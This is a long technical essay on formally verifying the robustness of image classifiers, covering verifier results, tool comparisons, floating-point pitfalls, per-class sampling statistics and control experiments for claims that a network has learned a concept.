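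### Verified, violated and unknown

A verifier can return one of three results for an image. "Verified" means it has proved the property for the whole ball. "Violated" means the property fails somewhere in the ball, and this result usually comes with a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network on it. "Unknown", which some tools call "unproven", means the bounds were too loose or the time ran out, so this result depends on the method and its settings as much as on the network.

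MathWorks' documentation for the MATLAB function *verifyNetworkRobustness* includes an example in which most results are unproven. The function uses CROWN to check 500 images of handwritten digits against a network trained to be robust. Of the 500 images, 38 are verified, none are violated and 462 are unproven. The text gives the perturbation as 0.01, but the code sets it to 0.1.

These results are compatible with the network being robust on any share of the images from 7.6% to 100%. The method, as MathWorks describes it, computes bounds and does not search for counterexamples, so the zero under "violated" is not reassuring. Another example on the same page verifies 493 of 500 images with α-CROWN, but it uses a different ε (0.01), so comparing the two runs does not show how much α-CROWN's better bounds help.

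Counting unknown images as not robust can create a difference between classes where none exists. Suppose that 80 of 100 boots and 80 of 100 shirts are truly robust, but that shirts leave more neurons with inputs that can change sign, which makes their bounds looser:

| Class | Verified | Violated | Unknown | Possible robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle boot | 76 | 20 | 4 | 76–80% |
| Shirt | 45 | 20 | 35 | 45–80% |

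Reporting only the verified images would put boots 31 points ahead, even though the two classes differ only in how easily the verifier can analyse them.

The problem also arises in practice. Ladner and colleagues report results for two networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The narrower network classified 66.0% of images correctly with certified robustness, and the wider one 60.3%. But the verifier timed out on 6.6% of images for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one. The true figures could be as high as 72.6% and 74.6%, so the wider network may be more robust. The Clothing/Footwear results are uncertain for the same reason. The true rate for DL2 could be anywhere from 31.0% to 67.6%, depending on the undecided images.

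A class-by-class report should therefore give all three counts for every class. If the possible ranges of two classes overlap, the next step is to rerun the unknown images with a complete verifier or a longer time limit, using the same settings for both classes. Results for single pairs of classes, which MathWorks' function can return, also help. For example, an unknown shirt image may be safe from eight classes and undecided only against T-shirt/top.

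### What a complete answer costs

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given region is NP-complete, a result that Szász and colleagues cite. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick because it only requires running the network. But a method that could always quickly find a counterexample or rule one out could also be used to quickly solve every other problem in the class NP, and nobody knows of such a method. NP-completeness alone does not establish how fast the running time must grow with the size of the network.

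In one benchmark in the competition, each of the 100 networks encodes a logic formula, with one input per true-or-false variable. A network has a counterexample exactly when some assignment makes its formula true, so verifying the network means deciding whether such an assignment exists. Four tools still solved all 100, with formulas of up to 100 variables, so worst-case hardness is a poor guide to how long a particular network will take to verify.

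The difficulty of branch-and-bound depends more on the number of neurons whose input can change sign than on the total number of neurons. With 40 such neurons, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations of signs, about a trillion. A good verifier checks only a tiny fraction of them, because one bound can settle a whole branch. Larger balls and deeper networks usually increase the number of such neurons and loosen the bounds.

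Verification still takes considerable computing time. In the experiment behind the CIFAR-10 figures above, α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 images on each of six networks, and 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, those 2,994 checks alone would take about 35 days if run one after another.

Verifying similar images together can reduce the total time. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* describes BaVerLy, a complete verifier that groups images that activate the network's neurons in similar patterns. It analyses each image separately up to an intermediate layer, then tries to prove the whole group robust at once. If that fails, it removes the image that seems to cause the failure and continues with the others. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking images individually, and in the best case it shortened a 24-hour run to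 6 hours.

### Choosing a tool

The annual verification competition is the best current evidence for choosing among tools. In July 2026, 13 tools competed on the same questions and on hardware of equal cost. The regular track had 3,373 questions about image classifiers, aircraft controllers and other networks. The table shows the top five tools, and its fourth column covers the benchmark closest to a small Fashion-MNIST classifier. That benchmark consists of networks with seven layers of 250 neurons for MNIST and two colour datasets.

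| Place | Tool | Questions solved | Proofs on the similar networks | Answers marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 3,108 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 2,679 | 24 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 24 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,991 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN is the sensible default for a class-by-class test. Its one incorrect answer came on a benchmark with counterexamples deliberately hidden from ordinary attacks. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, is almost as strong and could serve as an independent check, as could PyRAT.

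NNV is a poor fit for this purpose. It found 104 counterexamples on the similar networks but proved none of the 25 properties that the two leading tools proved. It also has a method for larger networks, but that method gives only probabilistic guarantees, which are not certificates. MATLAB users can instead use MathWorks' function, which can now run α,β-CROWN on networks saved in the ONNX or PyTorch format.

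Marabou and oval-bab, a branch-and-bound verifier, did not enter the 2026 competition, so its results do not show how they compare today. Casadio and colleagues and Flinkow and colleagues both used Marabou for their Fashion-MNIST results, so it remains the natural choice for reproducing them. For a new study, it would make sense to run Marabou and α,β-CROWN on the same few dozen images first and compare how many unknown results each returns.

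A simple tool may be enough for small networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searches for counterexamples with an attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting. It still produced 21 of the 25 proofs on the similar networks.

The competition is weaker evidence about whether a tool's proofs are correct. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they penalise a false proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 questions about vision transformers, the tool ACT returned a proof for every question, while α,β-CROWN returned 123. ACT may be better at these questions, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so false proofs would be hard to catch. Developers can also tune their tools to each benchmark, so the default settings may give worse results.

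### Certificates for a network that rounds

The calculations so far use exact numbers. Computers normally run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders.

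A certificate can therefore be correct for the mathematical network but false for the network as it runs on a computer. Szász and colleagues demonstrated this by building sums of this kind into an MNIST network as a hidden switch. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier they tested missed the precision-dependent switch and the hardest of three switches that depended on the order of addition.

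These networks were sabotaged. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also tested ordinary ones. For three image classifiers, including one for Fashion-MNIST, Murray searched the balls around certified test images for an image that the running network would label differently. The search found none for the networks as trained. Murray then added three million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the Fashion-MNIST network and subtracted its effect again at the output. In exact arithmetic the two nearly cancel, but the rounding errors on such large numbers remain. The change lowered the network's accuracy by less than two points, but the search now found counterexamples to 204 of its certificates.

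Murray calculates how much rounding could change the outputs for any input in the ball, and requires a margin large enough to allow for that change. This reduced the certified share of Fashion-MNIST test images from 83.65% to 82.16%. A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network, but general-purpose tools are not yet good at this. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), one such tool, ESBMC, made no errors in its basic setting but reached a verdict on only 162 of 912 problems.

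Rounding is thus unlikely to explain a gap of tens of points between boots and shirts if the user trained the network, but it is a more serious concern if the network was downloaded from a stranger. In both cases, it is worth recording the number format, software library and hardware, and running every counterexample through the deployed network, which may correctly classify one that only just crosses the decision boundary.

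### A certifier with a proof about its own code

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found several in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. To exploit one, they took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in the last. These changes cancel out, but they caused the certifier to underestimate how sensitive the network was. It reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58 in the L2 norm, which measures the straight-line distance between images, but attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of them.

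Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about code. The certifier computes a Lipschitz constant L for the gap between each pair of logits, then certifies an image if its top logit leads every other logit by more than Lε. The Dafny proof shows that every label the program certifies is robust, assuming exact arithmetic in the network and a few standard facts of linear algebra. The proof rules out bugs like the one above, but not the rounding problems in the network itself.

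On suitable networks, the extra assurance takes little computing time and barely changes the share of images certified. On Fashion-MNIST, the certifier took 20 minutes to compute its constants and then about 8 milliseconds per image. At an L2 radius of 0.25, it certified 83.65% of the test images, within 0.05 percentage points of the unverified program's figure. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and it works best on those trained to keep L small.

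Its results also need converting before they can be compared with L∞ results. For a 784-pixel image, safety within an L2 radius of 0.25 guarantees safety only within an L∞ radius of 0.25/28, or about 0.009 per pixel. That is roughly two grey levels out of 255, far less than the ε of 0.1 in the Marabou experiments.

Once the constants are fixed, the certifier uses only an image's ten logits, not its pixels. A high certified share for ankle boots therefore means only that the network gives most boots large margins.

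## Comparing classes: sampling, measures and uncertainty

The verifier checks one image at a time, so assessing the boot class means running it on a sample of boots. The class's robust recall is the share of the sample that passes. A boot that the network misclassifies even without perturbation counts as a failure.

Robust recall depends on ε, and two classes can swap places when ε changes. Critical ε, the largest radius at which an image's label is provably unchanged, avoids committing to one radius. A search can find it efficiently because a certificate at one radius covers all smaller radii, and a counterexample at one radius rules out all larger ones. Robust recall at any ε is then the share of images whose critical ε is at least that large. Here are five invented boots and five invented shirts:

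| Class | Critical ε of each image | Robust recall at 0.025 | Robust recall at 0.055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle boot | 0.01, 0.02, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 | 60% | 60% |
| Shirt | 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

Shirts look far better learned than boots at the smaller radius, but barely learned at the larger one. Someone who reports only one radius could therefore reach either conclusion. Plotting robust recall against ε for each class shows whether the curves cross.

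### Ten digits and three networks

Bosman, Münz and colleagues (2024) made the most careful class-by-class measurements in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*. They took three ordinarily trained, fully connected MNIST networks that had done well on critical ε in an earlier study. For each digit, they drew 100 training images and 100 test images at random and dropped those that the network misclassified. They searched radii from 0.001 to 0.8 in steps of 0.002, about half a grey level. They gave the verifier, oval-bab, one hour on one processor core for each query. In about 2% of cases, some queries ran out of time or memory, which makes the critical ε less precise.

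They ran one-to-any queries, which prove that an image cannot be pushed into any other class, and one-to-one queries, which prove that it cannot be pushed into one named class. An image's one-to-any critical ε is the smallest of its nine one-to-one values, because the classification changes as soon as any other class scores higher. To save computing time, they ran one-to-one queries only for the digit 9, because earlier work suggested that its error rates varied most between target classes.

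They compared the resulting sets of critical ε values with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. Here that gap is the largest difference in robust recall between two digits at any ε, counting only images the network classifies correctly. With 100 images per digit, the gap has to reach 20 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level.

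Bosman and colleagues conclude that robustness differs significantly between digits. Counting the p-values in their appendix shows how often it did on the test images:

| Network | Pairs of digits that differ (of 45) | Pairs of targets that differ for digit 9 (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| mnist_relu_4_1024 | 36 | 33 |
| mnist-net | 33 | 29 |
| mnist-net_256x4 | 38 | 30 |

Most pairs differ, but some groups of digits give similar results. On mnist-net, nine of the ten pairs among the digits 2 to 6 showed no significant difference. The target counts are a little less reliable, because the test assumes independent samples and these comparisons reuse the same 9s for every target. A paired test would suit them better. On mnist-net, the critical ε values for turning a 9 into a 6 seemed to form three clusters, which the paper does not explain. The clusters may arise because the network responds differently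 to different ways of writing a 9.

The choice of network mattered at least as much as the choice of digit. On the test images, every pair of networks differed significantly for all ten digits, in 30 comparisons out of 30. One network could be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different one, and the images that were fragile for one network were often not fragile for the other. A ranking of classes from a single network therefore does not show that one digit's shape is easier to learn than another's, because the ranking may be specific to that network.

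The ranking of the two networks also changed with ε. At ε = 0.012, mnist-net had a robust accuracy of 94.8% and mnist_relu_4_1024 had 93.9%. At ε = 0.04, mnist-net had fallen to 40.4% and mnist_relu_4_1024 to 71.9%.

### Where the misclassified images go

The figure of 93.9% must be a share of the correctly classified images, because robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy and mnist_relu_4_1024 classified only 935 of the 1,000 test images (93.5%) correctly. Bosman and colleagues, however, say that robust accuracy and robust recall should count the misclassified images too.

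Leaving out misclassified images makes the classes that a network handles worst look more robust than they are. The network classified all 100 of the sampled test 1s correctly, but only 83 of the 8s. Suppose that 70% of the correctly classified images in each class keep their label at some ε. Without the misclassified images, the two critical ε distributions would agree at that radius, but robust recall would be 70% for the 1s and 58% for the 8s. Robust recall is the relevant comparison for a claim about what the network has learned. The simplest way to account for misclassified images is to keep them in the sample with a critical ε of zero.

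### Five images per class

Small samples are common because verification is slow. *Case Study* (Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) verified networks that sort malware into 25 families. The networks receive each program as a greyscale image in which each pixel is one byte of the file. The study checked five images from each family on three networks and reports results by family for ε = 2/255.

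Fourteen of the 25 families got five certificates out of five on all three networks. Two families, Autorun.K and Swizzor.gen!I, got none on any network. The number of training images does not fully account for this, because Skintrim.N had the fewest (55) and still passed every time. Robinette and colleagues conclude that some classes are harder to verify than others, which seems right for the extremes. The results for the families in between are hard to interpret. C2LOP.P, for example, got four out of five on one network, two on another and one on the third.

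An exact confidence interval shows how little five images establish. If a share s of all images in a class would pass, five random images all pass with probability s⁵. This probability falls to 2.5% at s = 0.48, so a perfect score is compatible with a true share anywhere from 48% to 100%. The same method gives these 95% intervals for other results:

| Images verified | Interval for the true share |
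|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| 5 of 5 | 48–100% |
| 11 of 20 | 32–77% |
| 16 of 20 | 56–94% |
| 20 of 20 | 83–100% |
| 80 of 100 | 71–87% |

These intervals cover only the luck of which images were drawn. They say nothing about undecided images, which widen the possible range further.

Fisher's exact test compares two classes by calculating how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if both classes had the same true share. For 5 of 5 against 0 of 5, this would happen 0.8% of the time, so the difference is probably real even though the intervals overlap slightly. For 4 of 5 against 1 of 5, it would happen 21% of the time.

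Twenty images per class are better but still few. If the verifier certifies 16 of 20 boots and 11 of 20 shirts, the gap is 25 percentage points, but chance would produce a gap at least that large 18% of the time. The same gap with 100 images per class, 80 certified against 55, would be very strong evidence of a real difference.

### Choosing a sample size

The number of images needed depends mostly on the smallest gap that would matter. The table gives the approximate number per class for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The middle column is for a single comparison chosen in advance and tested at the 5% level. The last column uses a stricter threshold suited to comparing all 45 pairs of ten classes.

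| True robust recall | One planned comparison | Searching all 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 55% | 55 | 120 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 630 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,100 | 2,350 |

Fashion-MNIST has 1,000 test images per class, so even the whole test set is slightly too small to detect a five-point gap reliably. Techniques that verify similar images together, such as the one in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, make samples of a few hundred per class more practical, but the test set still limits samples to 1,000 per class.

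The stricter threshold is necessary because 45 comparisons at the 5% level produce about two false alarms on average when no class differs from any other. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0011 here. At least 82 of the 107 significant differences between MNIST digits across the three networks remain significant after the correction. The malware differences do not, because 25 families make 300 pairs, which lowers the threshold to 0.00017, and even 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 gives a p-value well above that.

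The same problem arises without a formal test when someone points to the best and worst classes. If a network's true robust recall were 70% for all ten classes, the highest and lowest results from samples of 20 images per class would still typically differ by about 30 percentage points. Someone who already believes that boots have a more distinctive shape than shirts will easily find an explanation for a gap that arose by chance. The remedy is to choose the pair of classes before running the verifier, or to find the gap in one sample and test it in another.

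### The same training with a different seed

Testing more images cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from testing only one network. A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order in which it sees the training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small convolutional networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% test accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per query.

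| ε | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The best and worst seeds differed by as much as 83 points in certified share, although accuracy varied by only 0.057 points between the same networks. Even the average certified share over ten seeds is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 34% to 75% at ε = 0.007.

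These results make it hard to read certificates as evidence of concepts, because ten networks with the same architecture and training images, and almost the same accuracy, would have to have learned the digits to very different degrees. Le and Cao similarly write that large gains from changing the seed provide little confidence that a model is learning the underlying structure. Some seeds may lead to shape-based networks while others do not, but showing this would require evidence other than the certificates.

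Le and Cao do not break their results down by class. A seed that makes a network more robust might help every class about equally, in which case the gap between boots and shirts would vary less than the figure for either class. Training several networks and calculating the gap for each would show how much it varies. A sign test can then check whether the same class is consistently ahead. If there is no real tendency, the chance of a result at least as one-sided as boots beating shirts in all of ten networks is 0.2%. For eight out of ten it is 11%. Five networks are too few for this test, because even for five out of five the chance is 6%.

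Picking the most robust seed and reporting its class table is a mistake for the same reason as picking the most striking pair of classes. Researchers who do this should limit their claim to that one network and check its figures on images they didn't use to choose it.

### Images the network has not seen

Training pushes a network to get its training images right, so certificates for those images are weaker evidence that it has learned something general than certificates for test images. The difference in robustness between the two may be modest for ordinary networks. Bosman and colleagues compared training and test images for each of the ten digits on three networks, and found a significant difference in seven of the 30 comparisons (eight, going by the p-values in the appendix). But with 100 images of each kind, a difference of 10 points would usually go undetected, so the other comparisons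 do not show that robustness was the same. A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025), found that in most cases adversarial training significantly improved critical ε on test images as well as training images.

Le and Cao tested a different kind of generalisation by splitting their 100 test images into two halves and checking whether the seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST they did, with correlations from 0.97 to 0.99. On a set of Mars photographs, which the networks classify by whether the ground has frost on it, the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. Le and Cao conclude that a seed that does well on some images cannot be relied on to do well on others. But the weak correlations may partly be noise, because the Mars networks differed from one another by only about 6 points at the radius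 with the lowest correlation, and chance can shift a result on 50 images by about as much.

Good results on one class also may not carry over to another. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) studied ensembles, groups of networks that classify an image jointly. They trained ten networks on Fashion-MNIST and took 200 images that all ten correctly labelled as coats. For each pair of networks, they used Marabou to search the ε-ball around each image for an input that both would misclassify. They then swapped ensemble members that often shared mistakes for ones that rarely did.

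The ensembles that did well on these coats also did well on other coats from the test set, but not necessarily on other kinds of clothing. On MNIST, though, choosing networks by their behaviour on 0s also improved robustness on other digits. Amir and colleagues find this unsurprising, since Fashion-MNIST is harder, and recommend choosing ensembles on images whose labels follow the same distribution as the training data. They studied ensembles instead of single networks and give no figures by label, so the result is only suggestive, but it does count against verifying one convenient class and treating the result as typical of the network.

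### Bounds that cover a whole class

All these measures describe a sample of ε-balls, and a boot outside those balls has no certificate. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, set out to prove something about every input that a network assigns to a class. They could not require every such input to keep its label, because any network that uses more than one class has a decision boundary, and inputs next to the boundary change label under the slightest perturbation. Their property therefore applies only above a minimum margin. For a class c and a perturbation, they look for the smallest δ such that

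if an input's margin for c is at least δ, then every permitted perturbation of it keeps the label c.

The tool VHAGaR encodes two copies of the network, one for the input and one for its perturbed version. It then searches for the most confidently classified input whose label a perturbation can change. The search gradually raises a lower bound on δ and reduces an upper bound, and it can be stopped at any time to give the current bounds. Once δ is known, certifying a new boot requires only running the network and checking whether the margin reaches δ.

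The bounds can also be computed for one target class at a time. In one MNIST network, blackening a 5-by-5 square in the middle of the image can never turn an input labelled 5 into a 4 if its margin is above 2, but guaranteeing that it never becomes a 0 requires a margin above 13. These bounds are the whole-class counterpart of one-to-one verification, and computing them doesn't require a sample of 5s.

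The results for Fashion-MNIST are less useful so far. They are for a small convolutional network with 550 neurons, an ε of 0.05 and a limit of three hours for each pair of classes. On average, δ was between 30% and 59% of the largest margin that any input could reach. The proven guarantee starts at 59%, but the most confidently classified images in the dataset reached only 46%, so it would typically cover no real picture of clothing. If the true δ is close to 30%, some pictures would qualify. For a small MNIST network with adversarial training, the guarantee started at 58% and the most confident images reached 73%, so it does apply to some real digits.

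The bounds are this high partly because "every input" includes images of pure noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that excluding them would require a formal definition of a meaningful image, which generally does not exist. An estimate based on 70,000 images from the dataset gave a bound of only 16%, about half the lower limit that VHAGaR proved. The extra fragility may lie in images that nobody would photograph, so a poor bound for shirts is weak evidence that the network has failed to learn shirts. A good bound doesn't show that a network has learned a class either, since a classifier that separates bags from sandals by average brightness would have an excellent one.

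*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies the case-splitting approach of single-image verifiers to global robustness, which requires comparing the network's outputs on two inputs at once. *VeriFlow*, by Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, addresses meaningless inputs by modelling the data distribution.

In an earlier proposal along these lines, *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) train a separate image generator for each class. A generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, say of a boot. The classifier is robust for boots if, for at least a share 1 − δ of random lists, every list within ε of the original also produces a picture that the classifier labels as a boot. Here ε limits the change in the generator's input, not the pixels, so its values are not comparable with those of an ordinary ε-ball.

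The results are meaningful only if the generators produce recognisable pictures. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, who correctly identified 96 of them. A classifier that fails on 4% of the generated digits may therefore be doing as well as people. The choice of generator seems to matter little if the training data are similar, since two generators trained on separate sets of digits gave nearly the same results. It matters more if the data differ. One network correctly classified 99.8% of the MNIST test set, 98.9% of the digits from a standard generator, and 92.8% of those from a generator also trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits.

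Those figures are for accuracy without perturbations. Measuring robustness to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 random lists, each with its own verification. At one minute per check, that is a week of computing for each class. Fijalkow and Gupta judged this infeasible and searched for counterexamples instead. A less precise estimate needs far fewer samples. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses Hoeffding's inequality to relate the number of samples to the precision of such an estimate. The inequality implies that 738 samples are enough to get within five points of the true share with 95% confidence, whatever the network. That share still depends on what the generator draws. If it seldom draws boots with high heels, the estimate will contain little information about them.

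## Ruling out explanations other than a learned concept

Even if the sampling is sound and nearly all ankle boots pass, a network that ignores shape might have done as well. In the earlier illustration, nine in ten networks that use shape would reach high robust recall. If six in ten of the other networks would also reach it, then starting from even odds, a good result raises the probability that the network uses shape to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If only one in ten would, the probability rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9.

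Verifying a thousand boots instead of a hundred measures robust recall more precisely, but it does not solve this problem, because a network that relies on brightness would do well on the larger sample too. The remedy is a check that such a network would fail. An invented example shows how much different checks can help:

| How the network recognises boots | Probability beforehand | Chance of high robust recall | Probability after high robust recall |
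|---|---|---|---|
| By shape | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| "Boot" is its default answer | 5% | 100% | 7% |
| By a simple brightness rule | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| By other, mostly fragile features | 20% | 12.5% | 3% |

Ruling out only the default answer would raise the probability that the network uses shape from 60% to 64%. Adding a check that detects eight in nine networks that use brightness would raise it to 90%, provided that networks using shape always pass both checks. The most valuable control is therefore the one that tests the most likely rival explanation, even if another control is easier to run.

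A gap in pass rates between classes also needs to be checked against other explanations. If boots pass far more often than shirts, the network may have learned the shape of boots but not of shirts. But shirts may also lie closer to their neighbouring classes, or the training may have favoured boots.

### A default answer

A network that always answers "bag" has low overall accuracy, but a milder bias is harder to notice. Adding 2 to a network's bag logit raises the margin of every bag by 2 throughout its ball, so robust recall for bags can only go up. The same change can only lower robust recall for the other nine classes.

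In the paper behind the AIhub article on spam filters, the classifiers sort images into two classes by comparing a score with a threshold, and they give certificates for only one class. As the threshold moves in favour of that class, its certified radii grow without limit while accuracy on the other class falls to zero. To compare methods fairly, the researchers set the threshold so that both classes have the same accuracy.

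The same idea works for ten classes. Someone can add a constant to each logit until all classes have the same recall on a separate set of images, then run the verifier again. The constants can go into the output layer's biases, so the network needs no retraining. If the gap between boots and shirts disappears, a simple bias towards boots was enough to produce it.

Training can create such a bias too. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and gave errors on cats, usually the least accurate class, a larger weight in the training loss:

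| Weight on cats | Accuracy on cats | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 92.9% |
| 10 | 84.1% | 90.8% |
| 20 | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| 50 | 93.1% | 80.2% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 60.9% |

The last network has the best result in the middle column, but its average accuracy on the other nine classes is about 57%, down from 94%. The middle column alone therefore doesn't show that this network learned to recognize cats best. These figures are for accuracy rather than certificates, but robust recall can be misleading in the same way.

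A report on boots should therefore also give the number of other items the network misclassifies as boots. It also helps to run the verifier on those items. If it can prove that many sneakers keep the label "ankle boot" throughout their perturbation balls, some of the robustness on real boots probably comes from a general preference for that label.

Images with no object in them can also show whether a class is a network's default answer. Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, gave 600,000 images of random black and white pixels to a Fashion-MNIST network with 92.16% accuracy. The network labelled only 12 of them as sneakers, so "sneaker" was clearly not its default answer for this kind of noise. It put the other 599,988 images in the remaining nine classes, so at least one of those classes must have received more than 66,000. High robust recall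 for that class would be more suspect, because the network may be giving that label by default.

The result is specific to that network and that kind of noise. In the γ-capsule network, "sneaker" seemed to be the default label for images that fit no class. A class could still be the default for blank images, uniform grey or handwritten digits, which are all easy to test. Adding noise to real pictures can also reveal a default. When Benz and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, overall accuracy fell to 41.6%, but accuracy on frogs was much higher than on other classes because the network also labelled many of the other noisy images as frogs.

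### Brightness rules and linear classifiers

A classifier can be certified robust without using shape, even if it has no default answer. Suppose a rule for four-pixel images calculates x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and answers "bag" if the result is positive and "sandal" otherwise. A bag with pixels (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) scores 1.6. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the score falls most when the first two pixels decrease by ε and the last two increase by ε, which lowers it by 4ε. The label therefore stays the same for every ε below 1.6/4 = 0.4, which is four times the radius in the Marabou experiments on Fashion-MNIST.

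The rule only compares the brightness of two regions. It gives the same radius for a full-sized image whose top half averages 0.9 in brightness and whose bottom half averages 0.1. As with the average-brightness classifier, shuffling the pixels within each half leaves the certificate unchanged.

Rules like this are linear, and their critical ε needs no verifier. For an image of class c, it is the smallest value, over the other classes j, of

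(z_c − z_j) / ‖w_c − w_j‖₁,

where w_j is the list of pixel weights for class j and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. A linear classifier can contain a blurred template of a boot, with high weights where boots are usually bright. But each pixel adds the same amount to the score whatever the other pixels show, so the classifier cannot recognise a shaft joined to a sole except as a set of fixed positions.

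For some pairs of classes, such a template is all that high accuracy takes. Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, verified support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest margin they can. A function called the kernel determines how such a machine compares images, and the linear kernel gives a weighted sum of pixels. They report these accuracies on 100 test images:

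| Kernel | Ankle boot or bag | Shirt or coat |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 86% |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 100% | 93% |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 100% | 92% |
| Gaussian | 100% | 92% |

The weighted sum clearly does very well on boots and bags, although its true accuracy could be as low as 96% despite a perfect score on 100 images. Telling these two classes apart is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned anything more complex than a template. A network has more room to outperform the weighted sum on shirts and coats.

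Liu and colleagues also compared the share of images they could certify for different pairs of classes. The share was lower for boots and bags than for the handwritten digits 0 and 1, although the machines separated both pairs perfectly. Liu and colleagues suggest that pictures of boots and bags may "carry more information" and so be easier to perturb. This reads too much into the certificates, because the researchers did not measure information. For the linear kernel, the certified radius depends only on the score and the sum of the absolute weights, so comparing those would be a more direct way to explain the difference. They had attributed the low shares for 4 and 9, and for shirts and coats, partly to how similar those classes look. Similarity could not explain the low share for boots and bags, so they added a second explanation, and with both available they could have explained almost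 any ranking of pairs.

A low certified share may also partly reflect loose bounds in the verifier, since their method certified significantly more images for the Gaussian kernel than an earlier tool did on the same machines. They compare each perturbed label with the machine's own prediction instead of the true label, so their figures don't measure robust recall.

As a control, researchers can train a linear classifier on the same images and calculate its robust recall at the same ε. If it certifies 88% of boots and the network certifies 90%, the network's certificates are little evidence that it has learned shape. The linear classifier should be trained against attacks, since ordinary training does not aim for small weights and would make the control too easy to beat. A network that certifies far more boots than the best linear classifier must be computing something a weighted sum cannot,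 though this could still be unrelated to shape.

### Distance and overlap between classes

Two correctly labelled images from different classes limit each other's robustness. If d is the largest difference between them at any pixel, their critical ε values must add up to less than d, because an image inside both certified balls would need two labels. For example, if a shirt and a T-shirt differ by at most 0.2 at every pixel, no network can be certified robust on both at ε = 0.1. For a boot whose nearest neighbour in another class is 0.8 away, this limit applies only at a much larger radius.

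A nearest-neighbour classifier shows how much of a gap these distances alone could explain. It stores the training images and gives each new image the label of the closest one. For a boot, let a be the distance to the closest stored boot and b the distance to the closest stored image of any other class. Changing the boot by ε changes each distance by at most ε, so the label cannot change if ε is below (b − a)/2. This classifier compares whole pictures pixel by pixel and has no separate feature for a shaft or a sole. It may be much less accurate than the network, so only the rankings of classes by robust recall are comparable. If both classifiers give the same ranking, the distances between images in the dataset may be enough to explain it.

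Overlap also limits how well any classifier can do across all classes. If sneakers lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and ankle boots from 1 to 2, a classifier that switches labels at 1 makes no mistakes. But at ε = 0.1 it cannot be robust for items within 0.1 of the switch, so it certifies 90% of each class. Moving the switch to 0.9 raises robust recall to 100% for boots and lowers it to 80% for sneakers. The average is still 90%, but the classes now differ by 20 points, even though the classifier uses no new feature of boots.

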